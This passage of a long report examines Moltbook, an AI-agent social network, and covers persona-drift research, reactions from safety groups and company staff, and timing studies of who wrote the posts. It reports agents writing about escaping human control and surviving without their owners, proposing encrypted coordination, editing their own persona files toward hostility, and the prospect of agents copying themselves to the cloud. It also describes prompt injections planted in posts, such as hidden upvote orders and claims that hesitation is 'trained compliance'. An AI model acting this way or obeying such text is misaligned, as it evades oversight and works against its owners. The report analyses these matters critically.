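Research on Alexander's third caveat had already appeared in January. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside a model when it stops behaving like the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play up to 275 characters each and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. The characters' activations differed mainly along a single direction, with consultants and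 reviewers near the normal assistant at one end and figures such as bards and ghosts at the other.

The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. They moved away in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness, although nobody was trying to break their training. Lu and colleagues then gave the models a role and then a harmful request. The further the role had moved a model from the assistant, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. When the researchers prevented the activations from moving too far, harmful answers to requests framed as role-play fell by nearly 60%.

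Moltbook had two of these conditions, because owners gave agents characters and the agents then discussed their own nature. This makes it more plausible that the setting weakened the effects of their training. But Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude, which most agents seemed to use, and they measured written answers instead of actions with tools.

Another of their results suggests that the effect may not last. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. An agent that plays a rebel on Moltbook may therefore go back to being an assistant when its owner asks it to fix some code. But an OpenClaw agent with the right permissions can edit its own persona file, and a role it writes there returns at the start of every session. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) refers to documented cases in which such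 edits led to changes of personality and hostile behaviour.

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that safety must erode in any isolated society of agents that keeps improving itself. In their model, agents repeatedly produce text and train on a selection of it. Since no information about human values enters from outside, the amount the agents retain can't increase from one round to the next. To explain why it falls rather than stays the same, they add that safe behaviours which are rare in a finite sample will drop out of training.

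Wang and colleagues' argument is reasonable for the system they describe, but Moltbook's agents did not retrain their models on one another's posts, and their owners and the rest of the internet constantly supplied new information. Some of the paper's examples from Moltbook, such as agents agreeing on false statements, resemble its predictions, but models can behave this way without any loss of safety training.

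Alexander thought an AI company might well get scared and cut off OpenClaw's access to its models, or retrain Claude to stay out of such games. He rather hoped none would. If AIs were going to behave strangely, he wanted people to see it while the agents were still "silly lobster-Redditors" that were easy to shut down.

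## February: what safety organisations and AI company staff concluded

Within two weeks of Moltbook's launch, several AI risk organisations had published assessments of it, and senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had given their opinions. The first judgements were based largely on the site's posts. As evidence of human involvement accumulated, later judgements depended less on the posts and were more about security and what happens when many agents interact.

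### Safety organisations

In its 2 February newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called the patterns in the posts "troubling" and the results "a harbinger". Besides the private language, the encryption request and the story of the agent told to save the environment, it listed two less famous posts. In one, an agent published an encrypted message proposing that agents coordinate and share resources. In the other, an agent wrote that its existence depended on its humans and worked out what it would need to survive without them, including money, decentralised infrastructure and portable memory.

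The newsletter gave two reasons for taking Moltbook seriously. First, the posts resembled behaviour safety researchers had long worried about, such as unplanned coordination and attempts to escape human monitoring. Second, watching agents interact can show what an individual agent is inclined to do, and a group may also behave in ways that nobody could predict from its members. The Center did not call for any particular action.

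The newsletter acknowledged that a prankster or an owner might be behind any given post. But its headline, "Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior", left out that caveat, and the newsletter repeated the site's claims that humans "are not permitted to post" and that agents pass a "cryptographic verification process". Jamieson O'Reilly's Grok account had already shown that this process proved little. If people had staged every example, the argument that groups of agents are unpredictable would still hold, but the examples would not be evidence for it.

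PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, responded to the posts with the most alarm. Its article *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment* lists popular threads about breaking "free from human control" and states that AI wrote them. Further down, it concedes that some were not authentic but says most seem to be. The subtitle reads "This isn't the apocalypse but it is a step closer", and the article ends by asking readers to join the movement, volunteer or contact their elected officials.

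It gets some facts wrong. It says that AIs have locked humans out of their accounts "in some cases", which presents Waldemar's single, unconfirmed story as several cases. It says that no AI regulation exists, although the European Union's AI Act had applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It also treats the number of registrations as the number of members.

PauseAI's main prediction was that models due later in 2026 might copy themselves to the cloud unnoticed. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's account of Moltbook thought an OpenClaw agent could already do something similar by putting its text files on a rented machine and opening a new account with the model's supplier, without needing to steal the model. This would be easier than the copying PauseAI described, but the supplier could stop the copy by closing the account.

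A commenter on PauseAI's article did not want readers to think the group considered the event itself very dangerous. The commenter said it had caused "at most mundane harms" and served as an illustration. They had spent a few hours trying to tell jokers and cryptocurrency scammers from agents that were simply talking, but found the site too large and fast-moving. They thought the confusion was the useful part, because a real singularity might feel much the same to someone watching it.

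ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, was much calmer about the posts. In *AI Agents Enter the Chat* (2026), it said that the agents were not yet capable enough for their conversations to be a cause for concern, and that nothing on the site should be very surprising, since agents with roughly these abilities had existed for some time. It thought people had probably directed some of the most viral posts, though much of the rest looked "organically artificial". It also doubted the homepage's figure of 1.5 million agents and guessed that the true number was at least in the thousands, which David Holtz's count of active agents supports.

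ControlAI also wrote that the agents lacked the ability to create a language that would evade human oversight. This is probably true of a full language that thousands of agents would have to learn and keep using. It is less certain for secret communication in general, because an agent that can run commands can use ordinary encryption software. Getting other agents to take part and hiding the keys from the agents' owners would have been harder.

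ControlAI was worried about "multi-agent dynamics". It says developers can't yet make each agent safe by itself, but even if they could, a system built from such agents might behave in ways that none of them would alone, and might escape human control. In its newsletter, ControlAI asks readers to imagine millions of agents as capable as people, communicating a hundred times faster, and offers a tool for contacting lawmakers "in as little as 17 seconds". Moltbook does little to support the argument about multi-agent dynamics, since by ControlAI's own account the agents there were too weak to show them. The argument depends on the expectation that agents will become much more capable.

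Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had traced the viral screenshots, relied least on the posts. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, quotes him as saying that agents that perform tasks autonomously are "not science fiction". He said the industry's "explicit goal" was to build agents that could do anything a human could do, but better, and that it was approaching that goal rather quickly. OpenAI's charter supports his claim about the goal, as it has said since 2018 that the company aims for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but Stewart did not offer Moltbook as a reason for one in these remarks.

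### Research institutes and evaluators

LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) reprints an article that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, first published on 12 February through its centre for emerging technology and security. Its authors state that they speak only for themselves, so the article isn't an official assessment.

They judged that many of the fears had "turned out to be misplaced", because people had prompted or written many of the viral posts, but that security was "a legitimate concern". They asked developers to make agents secure by default, so that a new owner who changes no settings gets the safe version. The usual advice to owners, such as running the agent on a separate machine or connecting it to a spare phone number, often stops the agent from doing what the owner wants it for, since it can't answer email that it can't access.

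The LLRX article identifies mischief as a cause of risk that the technical reports had mostly overlooked. Some people misuse agents through ignorance or malice, but many on Moltbook did it out of mischief. Once the world's media had reacted to lobster puns and complaints about humans, other owners had a reason to provoke or invent more of them. The authors thought this could lead the public to overestimate some dangers and underestimate others. They also thought a policy that dealt only with the software would "miss half the problem".

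Researchers at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian centre that studies global crises, also doubted the posts but worried about the technology. They wrote that bots prompted by humans were repeating patterns and playing the part of a superintelligence. Yet the institute's *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook* calls it a mistake to dismiss the site, and asks for guardrails to stop agents from leaking credit card details or typing them into fraudulent websites. Two weeks later, Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology named fraud and influence operations as the main danger, because a manipulator could use a network of poorly protected agents to work on a large scale.

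Scale AI, one of the firms that test AI models, responded early. Campbell (2026) argued on 3 February in *Moltbook, Agent Collectives, and the AI Risk Matrix* that groups of agents can behave in ways nobody can trace to a single model or prompt. Most safety testing examines one model at a time, so it could miss such behaviour. Campbell called this an "underdeveloped category of system-level risk" that ought to change how companies test models and look for weaknesses. Scale sells that kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding new things to test.

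Tech Policy Press made the same point about design, arguing that the way a site makes agents interact can cause harm even if no model on it appears to break any rule. On Moltbook, for example, a thousand agents that each repeat a post they find interesting will spread any link planted in it, much as agents did in Zenity's experiment. Checking each agent for bad intentions would not reveal the problem, because none of them is doing anything wrong.

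### Jack Clark's "wright brothers demo"

Jack Clark, in *Into the mist*, was far more impressed by the agents than Stewart or ControlAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model most of the agents seemed to use, and wrote the essay on 1 February for his personal newsletter, Import AI. He said reading Moltbook was like reading Reddit if nine out of ten posters were "aliens pretending to be humans". He called the site a "wright brothers demo" of agents collaborating at scale, because earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents in tidy conditions, while this one had tens of thousands amid "the messiness of the real world".

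Most of the essay is about what might follow. He asks what will happen once:

- agents have a currency in which to trade with one another
- people can post paid tasks for agents, and agents can post paid tasks for people
- someone selects the most useful threads and trains new models on them, and those models then join the site
- agents use the forum as a shared notebook, to influence newcomers and coordinate in large numbers
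- freely downloadable models become good enough to run such agents, so that no company can switch them off

The last item explains why an Anthropic executive might see early February as a favourable moment. As long as most agents depended on Claude, Anthropic could in principle have cut them off. But that control was already incomplete. Clark mentions that one of the day's big posts was about how it feels to change from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

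Clark expected all this to happen fast and to leave people feeling "increasingly alone" on an internet full of conversations they couldn't follow. He proposed "translation agents", which would enter these conversations for people and report back. He said developers would have to work hard to keep these agents loyal, since the agents would spend their time among "their true peers". He did not ask lawmakers to act, and his proposal would create another use for the kind of product his company sells.

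Clark's comparison with the Wright brothers is only partly right. Their aeroplane flew in 1903, though it was useless for transport. Moltbook showed that thousands of agents with different owners could share a forum, which was new. It was less clear whether they could collaborate. Scott Alexander's search that weekend had turned up abandoned projects and a few offers of help. Clark also largely accepted the site's premise, describing the conversation as driven by agents "rather than people", while Stewart was pointing out that same weekend that human accounts were behind two famous screenshots. Clark's description of the site is accurate only if agents were driving the conversation, though his questions about the future are relevant either way.

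The essay is not a statement by Anthropic, but Clark thanks Logan Graham for discussing it. Graham leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, so at least some of the company's safety staff knew of the ideas.

### Altman, Bosworth and other company staff

At a conference in San Francisco on 3 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Moltbook was "maybe" a passing fad "but OpenClaw is not", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026). The headline's "likely" is stronger than Altman's "maybe". He reasoned that a model that can write code is powerful, and that one that can also operate a computer generally is much more powerful. He did not say whether he thought the agents had meant what they wrote.

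Altman then named Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, as a tool with a similar ability. OpenAI had released a Codex app for Apple computers the day before. About two weeks later, it hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. According to Tech Policy Press, Altman announced that Steinberger would drive the company's next generation of personal agents. Altman's remark at the conference therefore favoured a product OpenAI was selling and the technology it would soon hire Steinberger to develop. The remark was also a reasonable forecast, and the decision to hire Steinberger is better evidence that Altman believed it than his comments on stage.

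Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's experimental products group, was more cautious at the same event. According to Reuters, he said most people weren't ready to give an AI full autonomy over their computers. His caution went against a short-term interest of Anthropic, which could have gained from new OpenClaw users paying for Claude, though it also sold agents with tighter limits.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was asked about Moltbook on Instagram and said he didn't "find it particularly interesting", according to a later Gizmodo article. Telecomlive's *Meta’s CTO*, which summarises a Business Insider report, says he thought nobody should be surprised that the bots "talk like us", because developers had trained them on human writing. He was amused, though, by the idea of people sneaking onto the site and posing as bots.

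Bosworth's explanation repeats the imitation argument, and Meta bought Moltbook even though the site bored him. The Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that the company announced the purchase on 10 March. Schlicht and his colleague Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit under Alexandr Wang. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* mentions reports that Wang had clashed with Bosworth over the direction of Meta's AI work, so Bosworth's Instagram answer is a poor guide to what the company thought. But the purchase doesn't prove that Meta found the agents' conversations important, since a company may buy a site for its staff or its publicity.

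Dhruv Batra, another developer who played the episode down, had worked on the 2017 Facebook experiment in which two negotiating bots drifted into a private shorthand. Fortune explains that the researchers adjusted the bots because they wanted them to negotiate with people, and a private language was no use for that. Newspapers reported instead that the researchers had been frightened and shut them down. Batra told the magazine that he was watching "that same movie" again, with the public reading intentions into text. He now runs Yutori, a start-up that makes AI agents, and would have reason to want people relaxed about them, but he also knew better than most how a false story about a secret language starts.

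Few people who work on alignment at the large companies seem to have published more than a passing remark. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made his joke about the first second of a roller coaster's drop in a personal post. ControlAI quotes another OpenAI researcher, whom it does not name, who thought Moltbook "a very big deal" because agents were now capable and long-lived enough for "semi-meaningful social interactions", and who expected a "parallel social universe" to develop.

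In one online discussion, a participant was surprised that so few people were asking whether Moltbook should change their estimate of how hard alignment is. The participant cited Alexander's second article alongside a statement by Jan Leike, a leader of Anthropic's alignment research. Leike made the statement on 22 January, six days before Moltbook opened, so it was not a reaction to the agents there. Another participant doubted that there was anything to explain, and asked whether anyone had died, gone bankrupt or gone to prison because of Moltbook. This participant also asked why "you are a lobster" wouldn't be enough to make a model act out *Accelerando*, a science fiction novel featuring intelligent lobsters.

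Steinberger was more worried about people than about agents. After reading the stream of messages from OpenClaw's users, he wrote that "AI psychosis" was real and that people needed to take it seriously. The term is used loosely for delusions that develop or worsen in conversation with a chatbot.

### A useful experiment at low stakes?

Several commentators who expected serious trouble from AI were glad that Moltbook had happened. Mowshowitz, who made the fullest case, argued that anyone could watch the agents because they were interacting in public and mostly in English. Researchers would learn where such systems fail and are most vulnerable, and people who had never thought about the risks would start paying attention to them. He thought the agents were still weak enough that someone could unplug the worst of them, but warned that a later one might copy itself to the cloud before being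 unplugged.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the exposed database bad but was grateful that Moltbook was drawing attention to AI's security problems "while the stakes are relatively low". He joked that this was "iterative derployment", a play on "iterative deployment", OpenAI's policy of releasing systems gradually so that society can adapt to each one. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, told people they "absolutely should not use" the site. He also thought its faults gave the builders of future agent societies a reason to do better.

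Moltbook worked as a public demonstration, since millions of people saw that agents could act without a prompt for each step. It was much less useful as research because, as Stewart had said, the experiment was not a clean one. The Turing Institute had run a cleaner version, Willowbrook, in which agents with believable personas lived in a simulated society. One X user, Tom Bielecki, had already argued for Moltbook over such simulations. He compared it to a contest of fighting robots, because owners had spent time altering how their agents worked before sending them in, and he found personas that could only take turns talking boring.

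The moral objection concerns who bore the risk. Mowshowitz expected some damage, but almost all of it to owners who had given their agents dangerous capabilities and left them unsupervised. "It's kind of on them, no?" he asked. His safety rule was to connect an agent to Moltbook or give it information worth stealing, but never both.

It is fair to say that owners who had read the warnings accepted some risk, but accepting that an agent could be tricked doesn't mean agreeing to let Moltbook's database expose the agent's access token and private messages to every visitor. Most of the exposed email addresses came from the early-access list, and some people on it may never have sent an agent to the forum.

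People who had no dealings with Moltbook were also exposed. An agent with access to its owner's email can read messages from friends, patients or customers, and so can a thief who controls the agent. The LLRX article cites a warning from Cisco that connecting OpenClaw to a messaging app gives attackers a way in through the app. Anyone who messages the owner there then depends on the owner's precautions. These people had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and most would not have known about it.

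Defenders can fairly describe the known harm as "low stakes", but that outcome was partly luck. O'Reilly and Gal Nagli reported the open database, and a criminal who found it could have done a great deal of damage.

The Turing Institute article uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" for the pattern behind Simon Willison's Challenger warning, in which people who get away with one risk go on to take bigger ones. On Vaughan's account, a harmless scare may encourage people to take more risks, whereas Mowshowitz and Hammond assumed it makes them more careful. February's evidence pointed both ways, since security firms and institutes published sensible advice while the number of registered accounts kept rising.

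Ball's proposals come closest to answering the objection. He expected people to create enormous numbers of these digital societies, and asked whether their agents should be able to buy cloud services unless a human had authorised it and "accepted legal liability". Such a requirement would mean that someone had to pay for any damage, including damage to strangers. He thought private companies would do most of the governing, because governments have little power over the internet. He had a low opinion of nearly every AI policy proposed so far, but called it "clearly insane" to argue that agent societies needed no governance.

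### Were safety advocates the alarmed side?

PauseAI was alarmed by Moltbook, while Bosworth was bored by it. Their reactions fit the impression that the coverage could easily give, that safety advocates panicked and developers dismissed the site. The others involved are harder to place, because people could worry about the posts without expecting AI agents to bring great changes, or the reverse.

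| Who | Worried by the posts? | What they expected from agents | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Yes | Self-copying models, perhaps human extinction | A pause in development |
| Center for AI Safety | Yes, though unsure who wrote them | Societies of AIs under weak human control | Nothing specific |
| ControlAI | No | Capable groups of agents that evade control | Contact with lawmakers; a ban on superintelligence |
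| Stewart, MIRI | No | Rapid progress towards very powerful agents | Nothing specific |
| Clark, Anthropic | Fascinated, somewhat uneasy | Agents that trade and coordinate beyond our understanding | Translation agents |
| Campbell, Scale AI | By the group behaviour | Risks that tests of single models miss | Better testing of groups |
| Altman, OpenAI | No | Lasting demand for agents that use computers | Nothing specific |
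| Bosworth, Meta | No | Gave no forecast | Nothing |

Stewart and Altman both thought little of Moltbook. They also agreed that autonomous agents were here to stay, but disagreed about whether that was good news. The company co-founder took the agents' conversations closer to face value than Stewart did, although Stewart's colleagues at MIRI had spent two decades warning about AI.

Developers such as Alex Reibman and Kevin Fischer had also written some of the most frightened posts of the first weekend. By contrast, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called the site "a pretty interesting experiment" that he had enjoyed reading, and reserved his concern for careless websites and AI-assisted hacking. Mowshowitz went further and told readers that people worried about AI killing everyone "love this". Scorn came from companies with agents to sell, but also from the newsletter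 of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, whose authors are hostile to the whole industry. It suggested that the excitement might be "a cynical boosting of the technology".

Eight people are too few to show what safety advocates or developers believed on average, and journalists tend to quote people who say striking things. But these eight do show that a person's employer was a poor guide to how they interpreted the posts, though a better guide to what they wanted done. The campaign groups that asked for action wanted governments to stop or restrict development, while Clark and Campbell wanted more technical work of a kind their own companies could supply.

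## February to May: studies of who was posting and whether agents influenced one another

The safety organisations and company staff had judged Moltbook mostly from its first days. From February, academics downloaded its posts, which were still public, in bulk. Some tried to work out how much of the writing people had steered, while others asked whether the agents influenced one another at all. They couldn't see what owners had told their agents, so they worked from the site's records of who had posted what, when, and in reply to whom.

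### Ning Li's timing test

*The Moltbook Illusion*, a paper by Li dated 12 February, was the most ambitious attempt to determine who was posting. It covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first fourteen days and concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

The method assumes that an agent left to its heartbeat posts at more regular intervals than one that a person is prompting. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by the mean gap. It is 0 if all the gaps are equal and rises as they become less regular. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

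Li ignored comments, because an agent may reply to a mention immediately, and scored only authors with at least five posts. That left out 82% of authors. The remaining 9,838 fell into three broad groups:

| Score | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

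An earlier version of the study classed 27% of accounts as regular, 37% as irregular and 37% as ambiguous (Euronews, 2026). In the later version, the regular share was 15%. Li attributes the changed figures to the longer study period and the decision to leave out comments. Both choices were reasonable, but if they can change the regular share this much, it is not a stable estimate of how many agents were acting by themselves.

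A score that indicates regular posting doesn't show who chose the content. An owner can write "call for the end of humanity" into a persona file, and the agent may then post such calls every four hours and be scored as highly regular. Li accepts that an agent may publish its owner's advertising at regular heartbeats.

An unsupervised agent can also get a poor score, because it may visit the site on time and decide not to post. Suppose an agent visits exactly every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits. The gaps between its posts will be multiples of four hours, and its score will be about 0.71, in the ambiguous range. In general, the score will be about √(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent posts on any visit, so it has to post on more than three visits out of four to count as autonomous. In reply to Li, *Autoreflection* makes the general objection that irregular timing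 doesn't prove that a person wrote the posts, even though regular timing is a sign of automation.

### How an outage can make an agent look human

Moltbook's shutdown after the database exposure causes a more serious problem. Li gives its length as 44 hours. Take an agent that posts exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown, and whose owner does nothing except give it a new access token. If it posts 21 times, there are 20 gaps between its posts:

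1. Nineteen gaps last 4 hours and one lasts 44, which makes 120 hours in all and a mean of 6.
2. Each short gap differs from the mean by 2 hours and the long one by 38. The squared differences add up to 19 × 4 + 1,444 = 1,520.
3. Dividing by 20 gives 76. The standard deviation is the square root of 76, or about 8.7 hours.
4. The score is 8.7 ÷ 6, or about 1.45.

This puts the agent well inside the "human-influenced" group, although no person influenced any of its posts. A longer record would barely help, because the agent would have scored just over 1.0 even if it had kept to its schedule for the site's whole first two weeks, apart from the outage.

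The paper does not remove the gap left by the shutdown. Li discarded gaps of less than a second to remove duplicate posts, but kept the long ones. In later checks, Li moved the cut-offs by 0.1, left out the four busiest commenters and tried shorter periods, but none of these checks excluded only the shutdown.

The outage can't explain every irregular score, because many agents joined after the restart. Li's figures for shorter periods give some idea of the outage's effect. 47.9% of agents active from 3 to 6 February posted regularly, as did 39.3% of those active from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the full fortnight. Part of the difference is probably due to the length of the periods, because agents have less time to change their habits in a shorter one.

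The heartbeat rule also changed during the study. *Form Without Function*, by researchers at the University of Passau and colleagues, reports from archived instruction files that Moltbook told agents on 5 February to visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent with 20 gaps of four hours followed by 20 of half an hour would score 0.78, so obeying the new file could move it out of the autonomous group.

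The Passau researchers also examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March. They classed 99 of them as irregular, yet software was clearly producing the activity. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. This suggests that software that works in bursts can look as irregular as a person. It is not a direct test of Li's scores, because these were extreme accounts and the researchers counted comments as well as posts. A person may also have written the scripts behind these accounts.

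### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li compared the timing with two other signs of human involvement. One was the content of the posts, such as advertising or phrases that report a finished task. The other was the owner's X account, which might have no followers or an automatically generated name. Neither was significantly associated with timing, and both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

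Li concludes that the three signals capture different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can order an agent to post advertisements on a regular schedule. But Li could also have got this result if timing were a weak indicator of human involvement. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method against, and acknowledges that the shutdown is therefore the main check on it.

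Moltbook had reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an event the researcher didn't arrange but that should affect some subjects differently from others. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-operated agents returned first and that the timing scores therefore measure something real.

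The check is partly circular. If an agent posted before the shutdown and again soon after the restart, the outage counts as one of the gaps between its posts and raises its score. The overall figure also includes agents that joined later and have no such gap. Early returners would therefore look more irregular than average even if no owner had told them to post.

The overall figure is also doubtful, because it matches the 37% in the earlier version, while the irregular share is 54.8% in the newer data. The share among early returners is still well above that, but by a much smaller margin.

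Li also gives two accounts of which agents came back first. In one, human-operated agents did. In the other, heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people did because they "required no manual reconfiguration", which raised the share of regular posters to 47.9%. But the token reset applied to every agent, so even a fully independent one needed its owner's help, and the order of return mainly reflects how quickly owners noticed.

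Even the dates of the outage are unclear. In the methods section, Li writes that the site was offline from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours. In the introduction, Li writes that it went offline on 1 February, and a start at 17:35 that day would match the 44 hours Li gives for the outage. But Li also counts 101 comments from the busiest accounts on 2 February, and *Form Without Function* shows a spike in activity around 1–2 February. Part of the site may still have been working, or some of the timestamps may be wrong. Li says in a note that the study was done under "extreme time pressure" with extensive help from AI tools, and that errors may remain.

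A better version of the check would score each agent only on its posts from before the shutdown, then look at when the agent returned. The shutdown could not affect those scores, but many agents would have too few earlier posts to score.

### Where the viral stories started

Li then traced each of six phenomena to the first post or comment that contained certain keywords. Li labeled a phenomenon "likely human-seeded" if the account that wrote that first post or comment had a timing score above 1.0, or if the phenomenon's share of the site's content fell by more than half after the restart.

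| Phenomenon | First match (UTC) | Author's timing | Share before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | Fell 2.5-fold | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Likely human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Ambiguous (0.88) | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Likely human-seeded |
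| "My human" | – | No score | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | – | No score | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Mixed |

Li emphasises that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the authors had a timing score, and a random pick of four scored authors would have included no autonomous one about 51% of the time. All four had also posted before the shutdown, so the scores of any who continued after the restart included the outage.

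Keyword matching is also a poor way to find where a story started. Li's keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and those for hostility include "humans are". The first match for consciousness was a post on error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought "an untrained system" was unlikely to write something so sophisticated, but the agents ran on highly trained models that produce such text easily. Hundreds of agents could also have started writing about consciousness without seeing that post.

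Li's conclusion about the manifestos rests entirely on their decline. Li argues that hostile posts largely disappeared because people had to reconnect their agents and prompt them again. Li may well be right, since owners who had told their agents to be provocative could have lost interest. But agents may also have seen fewer manifestos to respond to, or Moltbook may have removed some. The phrase "my human" declined more sharply than talk of consciousness, and Li attributes that drop to a disruption of the site's own suggestions. So a decline alone can't show whether people had been keeping a topic going.

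Li's best evidence of manipulation, which doesn't depend on the heartbeat, is that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those in the first ten days of data. They posted nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Somebody had almost certainly automated the accounts together, but their comments were varied enough that Li couldn't tell whether one person was behind all four. This supports the view that people were manipulating Moltbook on a large scale, but it doesn't show who wrote the famous posts, which had appeared several days earlier.

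### "Fundamentally ambiguous"

The Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies how harmful content spreads online, had been more cautious. It examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged authorship "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence posts in several ways that the site's design couldn't prevent. Li quotes this judgement and objects that the institute treated the difficulty "as a conclusion rather than a challenge to be solved".

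The institute was right about individual posts, because Moltbook's pages didn't show how a post came about. Its conclusion supports neither alarm nor dismissal, since it leaves open how a frightening post originated.

The philosopher Holly Lewis argues in *Autoreflection* that the timing of three agents' posts rules out "human puppeteering". The agents had unusual ideas, such as checking whether a skill was safe with a method modeled on the chains of transmission in Islamic hadith scholarship, which record who passed on a saying. The timing makes it unlikely that a human typed the posts, but an owner could still have asked for philosophy or for posts about Islam.

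Ownership records were also unclear. The Passau researchers found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all with exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were "no bot farms". That is hard to reconcile with the four coordinated commenters Li identified or with Wiz's January data, which showed many accounts per owner. The findings probably conflict because one person can open many X accounts. Nearly 99% of the linked accounts still had the default picture, and the median number of followers was zero.

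### Who produced the hostile posts

Riegler and Gautam, two researchers at Simula, had examined hostile content even earlier. They finished their analysis of 19,802 posts on 31 January and rated the overall risk "critical". They found prompt injections in 2.6% of the posts. The account "TheHackerMan" had published 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, with hidden instructions for agents to upvote the post and follow another account. Another account, "AdolfHitler", used persuasion as well as commands, telling agents that their hesitation was "trained compliance" and not their own judgement.

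Riegler and Gautam also reported that the "total purge" manifesto had a score of 65,306, although only 8,827 agents had posted anything in their data. They suggested real enthusiasm, vote manipulation or both as explanations. Manipulation seems much more likely to explain most of the votes, given how easily people could register accounts and what had happened with Shellraiser's score. A single account, named "evil", wrote two of the four highly rated hostile posts they list.

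Their report also found that average sentiment fell 43% in 72 hours, from 0.454 to 0.257 on a scale from −1 to 1. The starting figure is from 28 January, when David Holtz counted only 44 posts on the whole site, and more than half the fall came the next day. The average was still positive on 31 January. The fall is weak evidence that the agents were becoming hostile, and the first few dozen posts may just have been unusually cheerful. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 122,438 posts, used different software and found the tone mostly neutral.

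Later counts of harmful content were much higher. *When Agents Talk* classifies 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and *Form Without Function* classifies 27.6% of posts and comments that way. Most of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' finding of 21 pro-human expressions for every anti-human one is probably due to what the researchers counted. An agent that promotes a cryptocurrency scam is malicious without being hostile to humanity, and the Passau researchers count excessive flattery as manipulation.

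They also found that ten of 30,528 authors produced about a fifth of the harmful material. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial posts received six times the engagement of normal ones. A small number of accounts could therefore give visitors a very bad impression of the rest.

These studies support the security researchers' view that Moltbook was full of attempts to manipulate agents. They also make it unlikely that hostility to people was common. But they classify texts, and a text can't show whether an agent became hostile through contact with other agents or because its owner wanted it to be. Simula attributed the behavior of the two most prolific manipulators to their owners' wishes.

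### Comments without conversations

Holtz examined whether the agents were being social in any ordinary sense, using 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from the first three and a half days. Almost 95% of the posts received at least one comment, and the median wait for the first was 24 seconds. But 93.5% of the comments received no reply, so a typical discussion was a post followed by separate responses to it.

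Many of the responses were also copies. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven texts accounted for 16.1%. The most common text, with 2,623 copies, is a complaint about overworked computer chips that begins "we are drowning in text". It closely resembles the spam from the agent that was supposedly told to save the environment. Other common texts were advertisements for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency or requests for money.

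Researchers also measured reciprocity, the share of links between agents in which each had replied to the other.

| Study | Period | Posts | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 13,875 | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 137,485 | 4.1% |
| Li | 14 days | 226,938 | 1.1% |
| *Form Without Function* | 40 days | 1,312,238 | 3.3% |

The four percentages are not strictly comparable. Li, for instance, had only some of the comments and counted only those made directly on another agent's post. But all four are below the 20% to 70% that the researchers cite for human networks. Holtz's figure is much higher than the other three, which may be because agents had more mutual exchanges before the site became crowded.

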